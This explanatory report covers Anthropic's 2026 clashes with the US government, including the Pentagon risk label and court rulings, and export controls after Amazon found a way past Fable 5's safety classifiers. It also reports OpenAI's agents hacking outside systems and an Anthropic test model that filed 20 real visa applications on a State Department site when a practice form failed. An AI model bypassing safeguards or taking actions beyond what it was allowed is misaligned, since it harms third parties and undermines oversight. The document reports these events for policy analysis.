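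Observers saw the amendment as a sign that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was politically motivated, since the Pentagon had now given OpenAI a term it had refused Anthropic. The evidence for this is incomplete without the clauses Anthropic rejected, because the Pentagon may have offered Amodei a similar term that he found too weak. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that OpenAI's exact wording would probably not satisfy Anthropic.

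### "Very close here"

The talks continued after the designation. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei about his latest draft. He thanked Amodei for being fast, wrote "I think we are very close here," and added that he was running out of time. Anthropic later filed the email in court. Axios reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei also believed they had been very close to a deal.

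On 5 March Amodei said publicly that the two sides had been having productive conversations. Michael replied on X that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic.

His email and his post could both be true, though they seem contradictory, because The Information published a memo by Amodei between the two, on 4 March. Amodei had sent it to his staff on the evening of the designation. In it he described the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as "just straight up lies". He told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. He also called OpenAI's employees "gullible", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*.

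Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the leak put the negotiations in jeopardy. Amodei apologized the next day for the memo's tone. He said he had written it within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's posts and the OpenAI announcement, that it did not reflect his considered views, and that it was out of date. He denied that Anthropic had leaked it.

Michael's email is much harder to reconcile with the four-page risk assessment that justified the designation. He wrote that assessment on 2 March, calling Anthropic a "hostile party" and "an unacceptable national security threat", yet two days later he was close to signing a contract with the company.

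### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, and they send challenges to different courts. The company sued in both on 9 March.

| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Section 4713, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to function |
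| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First decision | Suspended the label on 26 March | Refused to suspend the label on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Set the label aside on 27 August | Upheld the label on 25 September, by two votes to one |

In California, the government's technical argument failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government then said its real concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model, leaving only its claim that it could not trust the company.

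The district court found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had given it no proper chance to respond. Officials had also broken the Pentagon's own rules, under which the under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The judge stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

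The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon from the start. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

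In September the D.C. Circuit majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot rely on old versions forever. Officials could therefore reasonably fear that the company would train Claude to refuse work they considered lawful and necessary. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

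Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deliberate deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label. Her point is strong because any supplier that updates its software could in theory change how it works. On the majority's reading, a secretary could treat almost any disagreement over permitted uses as a security risk.

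The 2018 designation still stands and lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, since the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

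### The meeting of 17 April

While the legal dispute continued, other parts of the government were repairing relations with Anthropic. On 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had announced six weeks earlier that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

By then Anthropic had announced Mythos, and the Treasury was among the agencies that wanted to use it. A Trump adviser told Axios' *Scoop* that the dispute had gone up to Wiles so that she could "hear Dario out" and work out a way forward. Both sides kept the Pentagon fight out of the meeting. Afterwards the White House called it "productive and constructive", and Anthropic's statement was just as friendly.

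Some officials resented Anthropic's return. One complained that the company was successfully using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government". Another said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products. The meeting restored Anthropic's contact with the White House, but the designation remained in place, and the Commerce Department still imposed export controls eight weeks later.

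### Substance and conduct

Anthropic lost its Pentagon work over a contract clause. Hegseth wanted every AI supplier to agree to any lawful use, Amodei would not sign, and courtesy would not have changed either position. A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that unless Anthropic agreed to the clause, "there isn't anything to talk about". But the $200 million agreement could still have ended quietly, with a polite handover to another supplier.

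The punishment went beyond what the contract dispute can explain. It extended to a housing regulator that had no need for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could have cancelled the agreement without calling Anthropic a security risk. The district court attributed the punishment to the company's public criticism. It noted that Hegseth raised the designation only after the dispute had reached the press, and that Michael's assessment cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust.

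The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the motive, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. But it reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while the California judge also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's order to every contractor. The refusal may explain the exclusion, and anger at the publicity may explain the two orders.

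If so, Amodei suffered for speaking in public, which he had every right to do. His leaked memo was a different kind of mistake. It appeared a day after Hegseth signed the designation, so it cannot have caused it. It may have lost him the deal that Michael thought was close, although Hegseth would still have had to approve it. Almost everyone else involved told Axios that without Hegseth and Amodei, Claude would have become the military's default AI. These people had their own reasons to blame two men instead of the terms they had failed to agree on.

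Altman's experience suggests that the order of concessions mattered. He accepted the Pentagon's principle first and won an exception three days later, whereas Amodei insisted on the exceptions before accepting the principle. But Altman also settled for weaker wording, so it is hard to separate the effect of the order from the effect of asking for less.

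## How were the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models imposed, and how were they lifted?

After Amodei's April meeting with Wiles and Bessent, Anthropic was back on working terms with most of the government, though it was still fighting the Pentagon in court. It lost much of that goodwill in the weeks before Fable 5 came out, over a disagreement about who was using Mythos.

### The list of Mythos users

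Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos, began in April with 12 American partners. Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies. Later it gave the administration a list of 111 more organizations, many of them abroad, which officials approved. Anthropic then told officials that about 50 others also had access, according to Herrera and Nolan, who cite The Washington Post. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, which also draws on the Post, adds that Anthropic took several days to name them, and that the administration responded by starting a review of export controls.

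One of the 50 was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Officials asked Anthropic to cut the company off, and a source close to Anthropic said it quickly did so. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that, according to the White House, the administration first threatened export controls at this point. The source said Anthropic had acted without any such threat.

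The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* interprets this to mean that Amazon's warning was only the final trigger. Gizmodo also points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and this version takes some of the blame off Amazon. But the Post is not the only source for the story. Anthropic's side confirms that officials asked it to cut off a telecom company, and Axios heard about the earlier threat from the White House.

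The White House imposed the June controls partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a source quoted in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. According to Gizmodo, the group was probably the Korean company. If so, officials were reacting to a problem that Anthropic had already dealt with.

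### Release and warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

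Amazon's researchers found their bypass within two days and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call he had scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to take it to Bessent, which he did the same day. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Nolan notes that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If that is right, Jassy was responding to a government request and had less choice about informing on a company in which Amazon was a major investor.

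At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's finding, and the agency concluded that users could remove the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

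### Friday 12 June

A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. In his calls with officials that afternoon, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

Quartz reported that President Trump personally authorized the restriction and chose Lutnick to coordinate the government's response. Lutnick phoned Amodei and told him that Anthropic had to resolve the issue quickly. He also warned Amodei that a letter was coming, and it arrived at 5:21 p.m.

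Amodei realized that the order meant taking the models offline and called Lutnick back that night. A US official told Axios that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the government intended to cut off Americans too, even though the order was formally about foreigners. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic publicly called the episode a misunderstanding.

Officials gave different conditions for bringing the models back. Sacks said Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Other officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic could fix a flaw, but it had no control over the government's defences, and no company knows how to make a model that nobody can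 jailbreak.

### Where the accounts conflict

The two sides disagree about how much notice Anthropic had. One official told Axios that the administration spoke with the company for hours early on Friday. Another told Politico that officials had been "begging them for hours", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic's source says the first call came at 1 p.m. On that account, the letter arrived more than four hours later, nearly three hours after the 90-minute deadline expired, so officials could have spent hours trying to persuade the company, but not "early" on Friday. Anthropic had also heard about the bypass from Amazon, but it complains that nobody in government had told it the matter was a national security threat.

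Officials and Anthropic also disagree about how quickly Amodei could be reached. An official said the company told them he was at a wellness retreat and unavailable, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The company says it took 75 minutes to get Amodei himself on the line, according to Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*. If that counts from the 1 p.m. call, he joined about 15 minutes before the officials' 90-minute deadline, which could reasonably be seen as either prompt or slow.

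Amodei most likely refused to withdraw Fable 5 and played down its flaw, but did not rule out repairing it. Sacks says Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially said this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. Sources close to the company say it never refused to fix anything, which does not contradict Politico's report that Amodei turned down a request to withdraw the model. The fix that officials eventually accepted took more than two weeks, so withdrawal was probably the only way to satisfy them within 90 minutes.

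The last conflict is over whether the government had approved the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the 9 June date several times and that the government did not object. Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that it received explicit approval. Administration officials accuse it of failing to "honor" the executive order of 2 June, and Fox Business' sources say the government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

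But Trump had signed that order only a week before the release, and the agencies had not yet designed its voluntary review, so on 9 June the government had no established way to approve or reject a model. Anthropic could treat the lack of an objection as permission, and officials could later say they had expected more caution. One official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. The complaint is accurate, since Anthropic had said so at launch, but it would apply equally to any other frontier model.

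### A narrow bypass or a broad one?

Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the main model's response when a request looks dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user can therefore get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic says this happened in Amazon's tests.

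Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, described the results as a small number of minor software flaws that were already known. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than Fable 5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who also thought the government's response was out of proportion to the findings.

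In an open letter on Sunday 14 June, a group of security specialists asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. The letter, organized by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, described Anthropic's new models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind, and they asked for an open and scientific process for judging such risks in future. Bracy counted nearly 80 signatories, while *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026), an Associated Press story of 16 June carried by Broadband Breakfast, gave the number as more than 100.

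The government thought the bypass was much more serious. The NSA found that users could remove the safeguards, and Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An administration official said other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing unusual out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have got with the same technique. Fable 5's safeguards hold back the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, and Haiku 4.5 has no comparable ability. The NSA was worried about what the safeguards hold back, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it the technique exposed without the agency's test results.

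The outcome of the dispute gives some support to Anthropic's position. The government let Fable 5 return after the company trained a new classifier against the one technique in Amazon's report. Officials would probably have demanded much more if that technique had shown that the safeguards were failing in general.

### From Amodei to Brown

Amodei spent the weekend phoning officials without success, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. But Tom Brown and Sarah Heck represented Anthropic on Saturday's calls with Lutnick and Cairncross. Brown, a co-founder, was in charge of getting the company enough computing power. Heck, a former career diplomat, had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term.

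Kahn writes that Amodei let others take the lead after the first calls because Anthropic hoped to make the conflict less personal. A source told Axios that there was never a moment when Amodei stepped aside and someone replaced him. The source added that Brown was useful because he could sit with government specialists and go line by line through how the models behave under stress. The two accounts are compatible if the change was gradual. Amodei still represented Anthropic at the G7 summit on 17 June, while Brown and Heck led the negotiations with the White House.

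Anthropic also sent three senior technical staff to Washington: the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, the safeguards chief Dave Orr, and Logan Graham, whose team assesses its models' risks. They were due to meet Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, and Anthropic had also scheduled meetings with the CIA and the science adviser Michael Kratsios. The company hoped to persuade the government's specialists quickly, but by Tuesday those talks had ended with the controls still in place.

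According to a US official, Anthropic came in wanting to prove that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning. CAISI and the NSA disagreed and sent it back to make further fixes. Agency heads then gradually approved the changes. The official believed Anthropic eventually understood that it had to be on the same side as the government.

Both sides had reasons to settle. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier in June, and investors would be wary of a company whose best products the government could switch off. Rozenshtein thought the government was also under pressure, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Politicians in France and Britain were already citing the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American models. On 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and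 develop a shared way of judging how serious a jailbreak is.

### Partial approval on 26 June

Lutnick first eased the controls on Friday 26 June, when he wrote to Anthropic that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Partners named on a list attached to the letter no longer needed a licence, and the exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

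Lutnick had released the version with fewer safeguards first, while Fable 5, which had much stronger ones, stayed offline. This order suggests that officials cared about who was using the model as well as how well the safeguards worked. After the dispute over the 50 extra organizations, they had reason to want a list of names that they had approved themselves.

On Tuesday 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick confirmed this on X and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with US interests. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. With both models back, the situation was effectively the same as before the government stepped in, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

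That is true of Fable 5 but not of Mythos 5, which only the approved American organizations could use. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners at home and abroad. Before June, it could add partners and tell officials afterwards, as it did with the 50. S&P Global (2026) described the outcome as a partial reversal.

### The terms

The known terms come mainly from Anthropic's announcement of 30 June. The company had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to this technique, not to jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

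CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This seems inconsistent with the US official's account that CAISI rejected the first fixes, though testers can think safeguards are strong overall and still want a particular weakness fixed. Officials had reportedly told CAISI that month to stop publishing its evaluations, so the public learned its opinion from Anthropic, the company it was testing.

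Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the testers.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its reports on threats before publication.
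- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic describes the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It had already been letting the government test its models for nearly two years, but the dedicated teams and computing power go beyond that. Anthropic set no amounts or deadlines, so it would be difficult to show that it had broken a promise.

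Anthropic was drafting the proposed severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to prevent a repeat of the argument over narrow and broad jailbreaks. The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work even of experts |
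| Breadth | It works only for a narrow task | It works for many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works at the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It was also setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

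The first criterion essentially restates Anthropic's argument of 12 June that a jailbreak matters little if weaker models can do the same. With the scale, both sides in the June dispute would have known what to test, but it would not have settled the dispute by itself, because Anthropic would have scored the bypass low on breadth and the NSA would presumably have scored it high. The proposal did not specify the score at which a government should intervene, which is what Lutnick and Amodei had really disagreed about.

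Anthropic's main concession was to block something it considered harmless. The new classifier also flags more benign requests than before during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. Users had already complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an answer from the less capable Opus 4.8.

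The government gave up less. It allowed Fable 5 back with safeguards known to be imperfect, so any officials who had demanded a jailbreak-proof model did not get one. It kept its influence over who could use Mythos 5 and its power to send another letter. Anthropic did not get the clear rules it had asked for, which would have been fixed in law and equally binding on all frontier developers.

Relations did improve. In an interview on 1 September, Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and that the company had done what the government asked, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). The next day he introduced Brown to ministers at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where Brown praised a post by Trump about data centres. Axios called Brown "instrumental" in repairing the relationship, though his calls coincided with the technical fixes the agencies had demanded.

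### Was the directive lawful?

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, revealing the two provisions he had relied on. One covers exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to all foreign nationals and did not explain what military-intelligence purpose the models served, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Anthropic also had a plausible defence in an exemption for software that is already widely available.

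The main legal doubt is whether Anthropic exports a model when it only answers a foreigner's question online. The government could argue that it does, because of distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But ordinary software poses a similar problem, since a programmer can, with effort, work backwards from the runnable version of a program to its human-readable source code, and the export rules do not count giving a foreign national the runnable version as a deemed export.

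Rozenshtein suggests another argument for the government, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop, for example, export-controlled hacking tools. This argument does not depend on whether the user ever receives the model. But Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous kind of answer.

Congress and the administration had both weakened the government's position. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. In 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that had put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the list of controlled items. But that rule would have done little to restrict ordinary users, because the weights never leave the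 company's servers.

On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in federal court in Washington. It argued that using a model over the internet does not count as receiving the technology, and that a model's outputs are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. Anthropic announced the end of the controls a week later, so the court may no longer have had an order to block.

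Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, defended the directive before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said other departments had not reviewed it and did not have to, because a letter of this kind, unlike a licence decision, does not need formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns, and said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

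Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, so the government had about a day to evaluate the bypass. Kessler's answer is more believable if he meant the wider risks of Mythos, which security agencies had been studying since April.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the executive order. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had warned in June that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about what their models can do.

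## What have the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta gained by going to the White House?

In June, Anthropic was bargaining to get back a product it had already been selling. Other company chiefs have gone to the White House to get permission to sell something, win public backing, or avoid new rules. Jensen Huang of Nvidia got the most concrete result, because he obtained export licences and a price for them.

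### Nvidia's price for export licences

Nvidia needed Commerce Department licences to sell certain chips to China. Under an August 2025 arrangement, it agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales, or $150 million of every $1 billion. Because Nvidia could not make these sales without a licence, it gains from the deal as long as its profit on a chip, before the government's share, is more than 15% of the price.

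The arrangement also gave the government a financial reason to approve more sales. Export controls exist to keep technology away from a rival, but an agency considering a licence now knew that the government would lose money if it refused. Taking a share of revenue makes officials' judgement of the security risk harder to trust, although they may still refuse licences and the payments do not prove that they judged the risk wrongly.

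Nvidia's payment is a fixed percentage of sales, so it is easier to check than the promises Anthropic later made as the controls on Fable 5 were lifted. But Nvidia was paying for a licence that the department could later narrow or withdraw.

### OpenAI, from Stargate to GPT-5.6

Sam Altman's appearance with Trump in January 2025 gave OpenAI the president's public support for the Stargate data-centre venture, which was valuable because the company needed investors and building sites. But the government committed to very little on how OpenAI could release its models, which became the more pressing question in 2026.

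At first the industry seemed to be winning on that question too. Politico called the shorter, 30-day review period in Trump's June executive order the industry's "latest victory" against heavier federal oversight, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The victory did little for OpenAI. Within weeks officials had pressed the company into limiting GPT-5.6 to partners they had vetted, and by mid-July they were also approving the members of its early-access programme, Daybreak.

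Altman's standing with the president therefore did not spare OpenAI the kind of pressure Anthropic faced. It may be why OpenAI received a request before a wide release while Anthropic received an order after one, but timing explains the difference equally well. By late June every developer had seen what happened to Fable 5, and OpenAI could avoid a similar letter by agreeing early.

### Amodei's dinner with Trump

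On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. Trump dismissed the proposal on social media and named Amodei in one post. *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Trump called such concerns a "hoax".

The two men had dinner at the White House on Sunday 27 September, their first one-on-one meeting, according to *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026). Barmann puts the dinner on Monday night, but Constantin's article was already online that afternoon, so Sunday must be right.

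Amodei arrived at a bad time, two days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation. His opponents had also sent the White House a brief that described him as having "deep Democratic ties" and cited the Pentagon dispute as proof that he did not trust Trump. Axios reviewed the document but could not determine who wrote it.

Before his dinner with Amodei, Trump said he would raise the slowdown with him, but his own view was "Let's go and let's win." His public position was the same two days after the dinner. At the launch of a government chatbot on Tuesday, he promised that he would "never stifle" the technology, Rugaber and colleagues reported.

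Amodei got a hearing from a president who had been attacking his ideas for two weeks, and he was at the table again on Tuesday. Barmann suspected that the dinner was closer to "kissing-the-ring" than to a policy discussion. Nobody outside the room can rule that out, though Trump had at least announced a policy subject for the dinner.

### The lunch of 29 September

The larger meeting followed a series of alarming reports about AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model the day before the lunch. In *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, Gold (2026) nevertheless expected the visiting chiefs to be "fêted" rather than reprimanded, because the administration was still rejecting sweeping rules.

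Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson hosted the lunch. Huang sat on Trump's right and Elon Musk on his left. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD also attended. Barmann's guest list includes Altman, but he was giving a keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company.

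The resulting one-page accord is formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company promises internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking into other systems. The staff who oversee the models must have enough authority to do so. The outside auditor and the board committee then check whether the controls work.

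These promises address the right problem. The New York Times reported during Altman's keynote that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee with its own auditor might have heard those warnings. But the accord has no enforcement mechanism, and the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what it contains.

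The companies' main gain was that they faced nothing stronger. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and Johnson told reporters that technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse. Those agencies pursue crimes and foreign threats, and none of them licenses models before release.

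The accord leaves room for legislation later, stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was "a start" and would not be the only thing the companies ever did, though Basu attributes the phrase "a start" to Amodei. David Sacks, by contrast, presented the accord as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

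Zuckerberg got the same accord as his rivals, and none of its terms favours Meta. Huang probably conceded the least, since the promises concern the control of frontier models and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Amazon's Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were on Barmann's guest list, but neither company signed. Both companies had joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023.

### Paying for data centres

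Trump also wanted help with voters in both parties who opposed data centres near their homes, partly because they feared higher electricity bills. He said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. He suggested that the data centres would have to go overseas if the opposition continued.

Some companies had already made a similar offer. In March 2026 the administration announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which AI companies pay for upgrades to the electricity grid and sell their spare power back to it. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud division among the signatories.

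The companies have a reason to make such payments, because a town that refuses a data centre can delay a project more effectively than a safety accord can. Trump benefits too, since he wants construction to continue without voters blaming him for their bills, so this was perhaps the easiest part of the lunch to agree on. Reports of the meeting did not include amounts for the schools, so residents will find it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

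### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

At the lunch, Trump said he would name about ten people to watch over "the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei the previous winter. The force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

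The task force's first action concerned Anthropic. The company had asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. A department spokesman linked the incident to the task force's action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

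Anthropic itself had reported the episode to the government. The task force responded by telling all developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. Its leaders warned that delayed notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Less than two weeks earlier, the companies had signed an accord to police themselves.

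The force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It made three decisions about who would do the work:

- Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the September accord.
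- Michael will design a system through which companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- The president's science advisers will write a report on the risks of AI to computer security and infrastructure, on biological risks, and on "model control and accountability".

According to the White House, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The next day, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of models, but these are also voluntary.

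In March, Michael wrote the assessment that called Anthropic a "hostile party", and he may now receive the company's reports about its own failures. He also works for the Pentagon, which buys from several of the companies that will report to him. Those companies have a reason to report only what they must, unless the system limits how officials can use what they learn.

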